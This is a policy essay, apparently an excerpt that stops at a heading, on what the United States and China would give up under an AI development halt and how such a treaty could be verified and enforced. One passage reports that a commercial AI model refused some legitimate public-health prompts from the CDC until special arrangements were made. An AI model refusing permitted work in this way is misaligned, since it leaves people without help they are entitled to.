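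States could also get more out of existing models. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task so that it can compare models fairly, and it says this limit understates what they can do. On its simulated networks, it allowed up to 40 times as much text and expected that even more would help. A state could therefore improve its cyber operations during a halt by using more computing power to run the models it already had. It might also want to update them, since a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had completed before. A treaty therefore has to limit further training too, as MIRI's draft does.

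Better cyberattacks mostly benefit one state at another's expense. If both superpowers gave up the next generation of cyber models, each would lose a weapon but would no longer have to fear the other's, so they would give up less by stopping together than either would by stopping alone. A halt would also give defenders time to repair the flaws that today's models are helping them find.

A new model would not give the United States an advantage for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were among those that matched older closed systems. AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps in closed models. If they do, the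 United States would give up a series of leads of about half a year each by halting development, rather than permanent superiority.

### Intelligence, planning and autonomous weapons

The American armed forces already use frontier models for intelligence and planning. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

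If states halted the training of new models, a version of Claude already installed at the Pentagon would keep working unchanged, though its knowledge would slowly go out of date. The Pentagon would give up better models, which could presumably read more intelligence with fewer mistakes and take over longer stretches of an officer's planning. But the public evidence shows only that commanders use AI models, not how much better they fight as a result.

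Autonomous weapons depend less on frontier AI. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers into it needs a small program that runs on the drone, and MIRI's draft does not restrict small training runs. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly uncrewed vehicles, and a halt on frontier training would leave most of that programme intact. Frontier models might matter more for directing thousands of drones at once, which is closer to what Amodei fears from China.

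China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". But its published defence budget has no separate figure for AI, so we can't compare what the two governments spend on military AI. Even if we could, spending on drones would be a poor guide to what either government expects from the next generation of frontier models.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

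In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over two limits on the use of Claude. The company had agreed in July 2025 to supply the Pentagon with AI for up to $200 million over two years, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI would make possible in surveillance.

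Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors if it didn't give way within three days. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

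Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies that relied on them six months to do so, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit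 Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing.

The government objected mainly to a company making the decision. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. The Pentagon official who led the negotiations said that Anthropic had wanted commanders to call it for permission if they needed an exception. That would be alarming in a battle, but the judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations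 beyond its usage rules. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those rules and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

Unlike Anthropic's limits, a treaty's limits would be chosen by the US government and would bind China too. A treaty could also change what counts as lawful, so a demand for "all lawful uses" is compatible with limits set by a treaty or Congress. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the United States would reject an agreement with China on autonomous weapons.

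The government's dealings with Anthropic are evidence of how much Washington wants the newest models. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official who had drafted the case against the company wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Some of this interest was defensive, since Anthropic was offering Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in software. Still, the government had several other suppliers, and it returned to the company it had banned when that company had a better model. A halt would prevent that kind of improvement.

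### Spreading AI or getting it first

The economic cost of a halt depends on how a technology makes a country richer than its rivals. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, by spreading it through the whole economy. This takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to factories and offices.

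Ding supports this with the history of three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most promising new industries, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through more industries. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's success in electronics and memory chips would make it the leading economy. Ding attributes Japan's failure to overtake the United States in large part to America's wider use of computers.

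If AI follows the same pattern, states would give up less under a halt than its opponents fear. Most businesses would still need years to learn to use today's models, and the country that did this best would pull ahead even if neither had a better model. Inference-only chips, which would replace today's chips under the hardwired pause, could make those models cheaper to run. Losing a race by six months would also matter much less than Bessent suggests.

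Aschenbrenner would reply that AI can do the work its own spread depends on. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it or invent a better motor. AI that could do the equivalent might spread in a few years rather than the decades Ding describes, and the leader could use each advance to reach the next one sooner. Ding's cases can't settle this, because none involved a technology that did research. But even very capable AI would have to wait for power stations, clinical trials and planning permission, so it would probably still take decades to spread through some of the economy.

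American investors have put large sums into frontier AI companies. By Sheehan's figures, OpenAI was worth about 40 times as much in May 2026 as leading listed Chinese AI companies. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much of the state's spending. Beijing's "AI Plus" guidelines instead set targets for AI adoption. These targets may not be met, but they fit Ding's theory much better than Aschenbrenner's.

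Armed forces benefit from frontier AI models that civilian customers and investors have largely paid for. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, reports that the company gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so it had far more business at stake than that one agreement. A halt would therefore disappoint customers and investors as well as the armed forces.

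### One model for medicine and war

States would give up much less if an agreement covered only military gains, but frontier AI is dual-use, meaning the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov, its version for national security users, to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts as well. The agencies that suspended or dropped Claude after Trump's later order included the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

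Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear treaties than in AI agreements. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons normally use about 90%, so inspectors can look for enrichment far above what a power station needs. But a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an army to exploit, so a limit on training strict enough to prevent the military use would prevent the commercial one too.

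Developers can try to separate the uses after training by making a model refuse dangerous requests, but this also affects people with good reasons for asking. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners made special arrangements. Refusals also don't restrain a government that can get a version of the model without them, as AISI did for its tests.

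A state could instead promise not to use its models for certain purposes. Anthropic's two limits relied on such a promise, and the company could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping it. A treaty would have the same weakness unless inspectors could see what armed forces did with their models, and few governments would welcome such inspections.

Dual use also makes civilian progress look threatening. If a Chinese company trained a better model for hospitals and factories, American officers would reasonably ask what it could do to American networks. Even if Beijing truthfully described the company's purpose as civilian, Washington would still have grounds to respond. A government that wanted only economic growth could therefore start the same spiral as one that wanted military power.

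### What each proposal would cost

| Proposal | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt by both | The gains from new models, and the chance to extend its lead | The gains from new models, and the chance to catch up |
| Pacing by the United States alone | A delay, and some or all of its lead | Less to copy from American models |
| Pacing by both | A delay | A delay, while still behind |
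| Ban by both on certain military uses | Those uses | Those uses |

Suppose each year's new models would raise a country's output by half a percent, on top of what existing models add. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, pacing that delayed progress by one year would leave output about $150 billion a year lower. A ten-year halt would leave it about 5%, or $1.5 trillion a year, lower by the end. Nobody knows whether half a percent is right. The true figure may be much lower for the first several years if Ding is right about how slowly technologies spread, and it is far higher if Aschenbrenner is right.

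States would give up much more in a ten-year halt than in a delay of a few months, so the losses from the first are not an argument against the second. A mutual halt would also preserve the current ranking, with the United States slightly ahead, while the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down alone. A government that worries most about its position may mind that more than the lost output.

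A ban on particular military uses would preserve the commercial gains from AI. Both countries could keep training, selling and using AI, and each would be safer from the weapons the other gave up. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, under which humans would take part in military decisions, would be such a limit if it were binding. It would still reduce military capability, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that needs human approval to fire is useless without that link. The side that expected more jamming would lose more from the ban.

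A ban on military uses of AI would do little about superintelligence. Even if every army complied, a company could still train a model that nobody could control. Governments may find such a ban easier to accept than a halt to advanced AI development largely because it leaves them free to take that risk.

### How the losses divide

A state that cares about relative gains will also consider what its rival gives up. Suppose that, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, further progress would bring gains worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China, and that each government subtracts a fraction k of its rival's gain from its own. A mutual halt would then mean a net loss of 10 − 6k for the United States and 6 − 10k for China.

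If neither government cares about the other's gain, k is 0, and a mutual halt means the United States gives up 10 and China gives up 6. At k = 0.5, they lose 7 and 1. At k = 1, where each treats its rival's gain as its own loss, the United States still loses 4, but China comes out 4 ahead. In this example, rivalry therefore reduces what both governments lose from a mutual halt, and it can make the one that expects to gain less from AI prefer a halt. This gives treaty supporters some encouragement, because people in these debates more often cite relative gains as a reason treaties fail.

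A halt is harder to agree on if both governments expect to gain more than their rival from advanced AI. Washington might count on its better models and chips, while Beijing counts on its cheaper electricity and its factories. If each expects a gain of 10 for itself and 6 for its rival, each expects a halt to leave it worse off by 4, even at k = 1. At least one of them must be wrong, but both could still refuse to sign. A proposal should therefore consider each government's own forecast of who would gain more, without assuming that the two forecasts agree.

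Anyone proposing an agreement must count only the gains it would prevent. If the agreement halts the development of new models, these are the gains those models would have brought during the halt, beyond what states could get from existing models by adding computing power and using them better. Military and economic gains need separate estimates because two rivals that give up the same weapon are each safer from the other, which offsets part of the loss, whereas both lose the benefits of a medicine that nobody discovers. If officials expect a lead to last for decades when followers have been catching up within months, the proposer should explain what would have to change for the lead to last that long.

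Finally, the estimate should specify when the halt would be agreed. A halt agreed before GPT-6 Astra would have denied both governments abilities that at least one of them can now keep. A later halt would let them keep more capable models, which may make it easier to accept, but the models left in use would also be more dangerous.

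## Whether each side can check the other

A government that gives up new AI models will want to know that its rival has done the same. The rival could in principle show this by opening its laboratories and data centres to inspectors, who cost far less than an arms race, but rivals seldom let each other in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security.

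In one model of arms control, a state could secretly arm, and its rival could respond by arming too or by attacking. Spies give the rival some chance of noticing. Inspectors give it a better chance, but they also learn things that would help it in a war, such as where the air defences are weak. For an agreement to work, inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement.

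Suppose inspectors have to visit 20 military bases to make cheating too risky, and an attack becomes tempting once they have seen 30. The two states can agree on any number in between. If inspectors have to visit 40 bases, no number works, and the states will go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

The model predicts that states will limit weapons that spies and satellites can count without inspectors, will accept inspections that reveal little beyond the weapons being limited, and will otherwise reach no agreement. Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They never limited aircraft, because a factory could quickly switch from airliners to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because it didn't want France to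 learn that British stocks of war material were dangerously low.

During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972, when they had much better satellites. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because mobile launchers could move at night. The United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. American officials instead proposed inspecting a single factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

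No such compromise was available in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared for his life. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question the office that had hidden the programmes and was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

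The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered a great deal. But we can't tell from three periods how often it was the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it.

### A convention without inspectors

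Checking is harder when a technology has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and businesses use them. The more widely a technology is used, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will come across. Military and civilian nuclear plants look alike, but they serve few purposes, so states could admit inspectors without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and today's satellites are in use almost everywhere, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and the only agreement they found in it is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

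The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and any formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

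Inspectors might have caught it sooner, but governments have been reluctant to let them in. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories, arguing that the visits would endanger its defence research and its companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats.

A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would have some of Biopreparat's advantages, since the work looks civilian and few of the people involved need to know its purpose. But an anthrax laboratory can fit into one building, while a frontier training run needs a hundred thousand chips and as much electricity as a town. Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for agreements to limit military AI systems, because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems that armies and companies use for many other things. A limit on chips or on very large training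 runs avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's code.

A technology can also become easier to check. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and American intelligence could easily tell them from space rockets. The hardwired pause is meant to bring about a similar change with chips, since a factory that made only inference chips would have no innocent reason to produce any other kind.

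Limits that are easier to check often require states to give up more. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars and perhaps relied on spies to enforce the ban. They would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries too. Ending the production of training chips is a milder version of the same trade-off.

### Ways of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared data centres are used as their owners claim, and confirming that no undeclared ones exist. It proposes six layers of checks. Three use technology (security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services). *Mechanisms to Verify International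 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, covers a similar range of methods and found that the great majority needed years of research.

Most of these checks depend on knowing where the chips are, so governments could start with a registry like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors could use cameras to check that chips stay in their data centres, and could follow new chips from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that nobody can at present build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips. A registry can reveal that chips are missing, but not what the rest are being used for. It also shows a rival where a country keeps its computing power, which would be useful in a war. Governments could begin counting immediately, but smugglers may already have taken $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s at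 the price of about $31,000 each implied by MIRI's figures.

Satellites can already find large data centres without anyone's permission, and they reveal little that is secret, since any country with good satellites can see the same buildings. If current trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and it would be very hard to hide that much electricity use. During a pause, however, a violator might need much less. With servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as many legitimate data centres.

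Satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a model or running one. Power meters inside the building might help, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably mislead anyone who relied on them alone. Like Baker and colleagues, they prefer to have the operator log what its chips have done and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work. MIRI's draft also relies on sample reruns. Inspectors then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The reruns would expose models and code unless they took place in a data centre that both governments trusted, and no such data centre exists.

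Devices in or beside the chips could reveal the most about a violation while exposing the least other information. A chip could record its work in a form that proves what it did without showing the model to inspectors. Its response time to servers in known places could also show roughly where it is. Some chips already have security features that would help, but a determined government may be able to defeat them. China would also have to trust features designed by an American company. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any.

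Devices that both governments had examined might be more acceptable. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Chips with built-in networking limits, which would prevent anyone from joining thousands of them into a training cluster, don't exist yet and are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also casts doubt on how long such limits would be useful, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the technique is improving quickly.

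Human inspectors don't need new technology. AI Frontiers would have them work alongside a company's staff while AI agents search its data for signs of a violation. Inspectors would probably notice any large training run in a laboratory they could enter freely, but they would also see the design of the next model, customers' data, and any work the company did for its armed forces. Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet. Governments could start inspections now, but these would reveal more confidential information than any other check, and the least revealing checks aren't ready.

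Intelligence services already watch foreign AI projects, and they can look for data centres that inspectors never visit. They don't need the other country to grant them access, so an agreement that relied on them would require that country to expose little more than it already does. But a government that accuses its rival on secret evidence may have to either reveal its sources or ask other countries to take its word, which many would refuse to do after the Iraq war.

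Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are cheap, have precedents, and could begin soon. They can detect almost any kind of violation, including a hidden project, because people have to build and run it. Staff might also reveal lawful secrets, so Baker and colleagues would restrict reports to violations and keep them confidential. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that chose loyal employees and intimidated the others. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior official defected to the West until 1989.

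Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violator would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But taps and sensors can't detect activity at a data centre where nobody has installed them. If only the three layers that rely on people could find a hidden site, the chance of escape would rise to 12.5%. It would be higher still if the same fear kept both whistleblowers and interviewees quiet.

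### How long a breach would take

Breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn a breach into a decisive gain, has to be longer than the time others need to detect the breach and respond.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. A violator with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 145 days to perform that many. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that, so the whole fleet would perform about 4 × 10^19 a second.

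These inputs are reasonable approximations. The 40% is close to what Meta reported for Llama 3. The speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, and a developer that could train entirely in 8-bit might halve the time. The figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate. Newer chips are faster, so a violator would need fewer of them.

A copy of Grok 4 wouldn't give anyone a decisive gain, since better models already exist. The table therefore also covers the case where a dangerous model would take ten times as much computation to train as Grok 4. Both cases assume that training efficiency triples every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues used in MIRI's draft treaty.

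| Years from now | H100s needed to match Grok 4 in 145 days | Time for 100,000 H100s to train the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 4 years |
| 1 | 33,000 | 16 months |
| 2 | 11,000 | 161 days |
| 3 | 3,700 | 54 days |
| 4 | 1,200 | 18 days |

Now suppose a registry updated every 90 days is the only check. Investigators take another 30 days to confirm a breach, and governments take 90 days to agree on a response and carry it out. Detecting and responding to a breach therefore takes 210 days in the worst case. The agreement is safe at first, because the dangerous model would take four years to build, but after about 21 months the breakout time falls below 210 days. Daily monitoring would save nearly three months, which at this rate of progress would keep the agreement safe for about six months longer.

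Slowing research would help much more. If efficiency improved by 50% each year instead of tripling, the breakout time would stay above 210 days for nearly five years. This is the best argument for MIRI's unpopular restrictions on research. Governments could also reduce the number of training chips anyone holds, but if efficiency kept tripling each year, as it has historically, they would have to remove two-thirds of the chips every year just to keep the breakout time constant.

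More efficient training also makes detection harder. In two years, a training run on 11,000 H100s could match Grok 4. The chips would cost about $350 million and draw roughly 15 megawatts, so many more countries could afford them, and satellites would be much less useful for finding them. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for rules on runs that use thousands of chips for months, but if efficiency kept tripling, matching Grok 4 would take fewer than a thousand chips within five years.

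*AI breakout time* follows the approach of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends two to three years, because the speed of progress is hard to predict and an estimate of three years might turn out to be one. It proposes lowering the permitted level of capability if someone leaks a better training method. It also proposes destroying the weights of some of the best existing models, including GPT-6, since they could help a violator with its research. Destroying them would lengthen the breakout time, but governments would have to give up models they already use, and nobody could recall the open-weight models that people have downloaded.

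Governments may also take much longer than 90 days to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers some evidence for this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 and left it five years later. A similar delay would be longer than any breakout time in the table.

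In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can respond only slowly could still safely sign an agreement with a rival that can arm quickly, provided inspectors noticed every breach at once and learned nothing else. The rival would be arming anyway without the agreement, so the state loses nothing by signing. For AI, this works only if pausing doesn't reduce a country's ability to respond. A government that had retired its training chips and dispersed its researchers would take longer to catch up than one that had never stopped racing.

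### Confidence in a pause and doubts about today's tools

In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues conclude that a hardwired pause is feasible and likely to last if governments set it up properly, largely because a violator would need many chips for a long time. Jeremie Harris is much less confident, and told Shapira that the United States can't yet verify a Chinese halt.

The two judgments are about different moments. Eichengreen and colleagues describe a system that would take years to build, with closely watched factories and new chips. They warn that the pause may fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and accept that violations could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient. Harris imagines the days after a disaster, when two frightened leaders would have to rely on whatever tools were available.

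Baker and colleagues' findings support both views. They outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. AI Frontiers would reply that inspectors could do the checking now. They probably could if Beijing and Washington gave them full access to their laboratories, but neither government has offered anything close to that. For a deal made in the next year or two, it is therefore safer to plan on Harris's judgment.

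Preparation could bring the two views closer together. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Engineers from both countries could test devices on a small cluster of chips long before anyone agreed to a limit. This would cost little and commit neither government to a pause. So far, however, Washington has described the dialogue as covering only tests and incidents.

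### What a verification plan has to show

An author who says that governments could verify an agreement should first describe the smallest breach that would matter, including how many chips it would take and for how long. "Large training runs" is too vague, because the same methods may catch a violator with 100,000 chips and miss one with 5,000. The author can then estimate the breakout time, compare it with realistic delays in detection and response, and repeat the calculation for each year of the agreement. If detection and response would be too slow by the third year at the historical rate of progress, the plan needs research restrictions, fewer chips or an expiry date.

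The plan should also say what else each check would reveal, and whether both governments would accept it on their own territory. They may not value inspections equally, because American companies and newspapers already publish a great deal about American AI. Beijing can learn much of what it needs without inspectors, while Washington would depend on them more. During the Cold War, the same difference in openness led the United States to demand inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them. Inspectors from a neutral country could reduce the danger of spying, but only if both governments believed that neither could infiltrate the team the way the CIA infiltrated inspections in Iraq.

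False alarms need as much attention as missed violations. Suppose a rival cheats in 5% of years, and monitoring catches 90% of the cheating but also raises an alarm in 10% of honest years. In 1,000 years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be wrong. Punishing the rival after every alarm would soon destroy the agreement, but waiting for certainty might take longer than the breakout time. The plan therefore needs a second, more intrusive check after each alarm, and both governments have to accept it before they sign.

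Finally, the plan should list which methods would work on the day of signing. If it depends on chips or sensors that don't exist yet, it should explain how governments would check on each other in the meantime. They might have to admit far more inspectors in the early years, when they would presumably trust each other least, than they would later.

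## What would make states join and stay

Inspectors may be able to count every chip in a country, but they can't make its government join an agreement or stay in one, and no international court or police force can either. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must gain by joining and lose by leaving, given how the others would react.

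Barrett found that large coalitions are hardest to hold together when cooperation would bring the largest gains. Suppose each of ten identical countries would lose 6 by restraining itself, and each country's restraint would benefit all ten equally. A coalition restrains itself only if its members together gain more than they lose.

| Benefit to each country when one restrains itself | Largest coalition that holds | Gain per member | Gain per country if all ten took part |
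|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, three members get 3 × 2.5 − 6 = 1.5 each. If one left, the other two would get 2 × 2.5 − 6 = −1 each and would stop restraining themselves, so nobody leaves. With four members, a country that left would still benefit from the other three's restraint and would get 7.5 instead of 4. All ten countries stay only in the last row, where they gain very little from cooperating.

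Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports the same pattern for climate policy. In his simple model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, no matter how many countries there are or how much damage emissions do.

That is less discouraging for AI, because two countries have nearly all the frontier developers. Rendall and colleagues think both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. If both governments came to share that view, a coalition of two could hold, since each would know that leaving would restart the race. But once training becomes cheap enough for a third or fourth country to matter, each newcomer can stay out while the first two hold back. A newcomer could also do more harm than a country outside a climate treaty, which only adds its own emissions, because it could build the superintelligence that everyone else had given up.

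### Why long deals are hard to sign

In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that governments bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. The same expectation helps compliance, since they have more to lose by breaking the deal. Suppose better terms are worth 1 unit a year to a government, and it loses 0.5 units for each month without a deal. It would hold out for up to four months to improve a two-year deal and up to 20 months to improve a ten-year one.

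Fearon's point matters most for an agreement that locks in its members' ranking. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan accepted this in 1922, demanded equality in the 1930s, and left when it didn't get it. A ten-year halt could require China to accept second place for almost as long as Japan did. Negotiations might also be slow. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that START took nine years of intermittent talks. If AI negotiations took that long, models would be very different by the time they finished.

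A short, renewable deal would lower the stakes, but each side would have less reason to comply as the deal neared its end. Negotiators could instead set a ceiling on capabilities. The United States would stop when it reached the ceiling, and China could catch up some months later, so Beijing would not be agreeing to stay behind. Washington would have to give up its lead, and would presumably bargain hard over that.

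### Three devices

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members stopped buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and then stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost more customers and suppliers each time another country joined, and a manufacturer gained little by moving to a country outside the treaty.

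The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and from 1991 a fund paid their additional cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after the members agreed to create the fund. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

The members used the same tools to keep countries compliant. When Russia missed its deadline in 1996, they restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close the factories that made them, which stopped production by the end of 2000. But cooperation was unusually easy to secure in this case, because industry found substitutes quickly and the United States expected to benefit even if it acted alone.

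Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Several governments refused to renounce the bomb permanently, much as Fearon's argument would predict, so the treaty first ran for 25 years. Members made it permanent in 1995. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

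Exceptions have weakened the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to supply India's civilian programme anyway, so India got the treaty's reward without giving up its weapons.

Members of Nordhaus's proposed climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and penalize non-members with a uniform tariff on everything imported from them. He calculates that a fairly low tariff, which Peterson gives as 4% in *Climate Club*, would bring high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. Without a penalty, the only stable coalitions in Nordhaus's model cut emissions very little. The G7 countries set up a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no such tariff, so nobody has tested the idea.

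Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, which states impose through the activity being governed, from external ones, such as tariffs, which come from another part of their relationship. A government that responds to a rival's racing by racing too imposes an internal penalty, and in AI this may endanger everyone, including itself. Nordhaus reports that Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few that got countries to contribute much more to a global public good than they would have anyway, and that those few had external penalties.

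### Rewards and penalties for AI

MIRI's draft treaty has something like Montreal's trade limits, since members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building up to this in stages, with countries that control chip exports first forming a Secure Chips Agreement and later using it to support an international AI agency's inspections. Chips suit the purpose well because withholding them also slows the AI development that members fear. By contrast, a tariff on shoes under Nordhaus's plan would not directly reduce a country's emissions.

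Rewards are harder to find for a country as rich as China. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company has automated most remote work, and China threatens war if the United States goes further. The two governments agree to monitor mainly American development, and China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of America's economic gains. The United States would give up little by sharing older models, but China can already make models a few months behind the best, so it would gain little from them. Money would be more useful to China, but Washington would be paying its main rival.

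### Threatening to throttle trade

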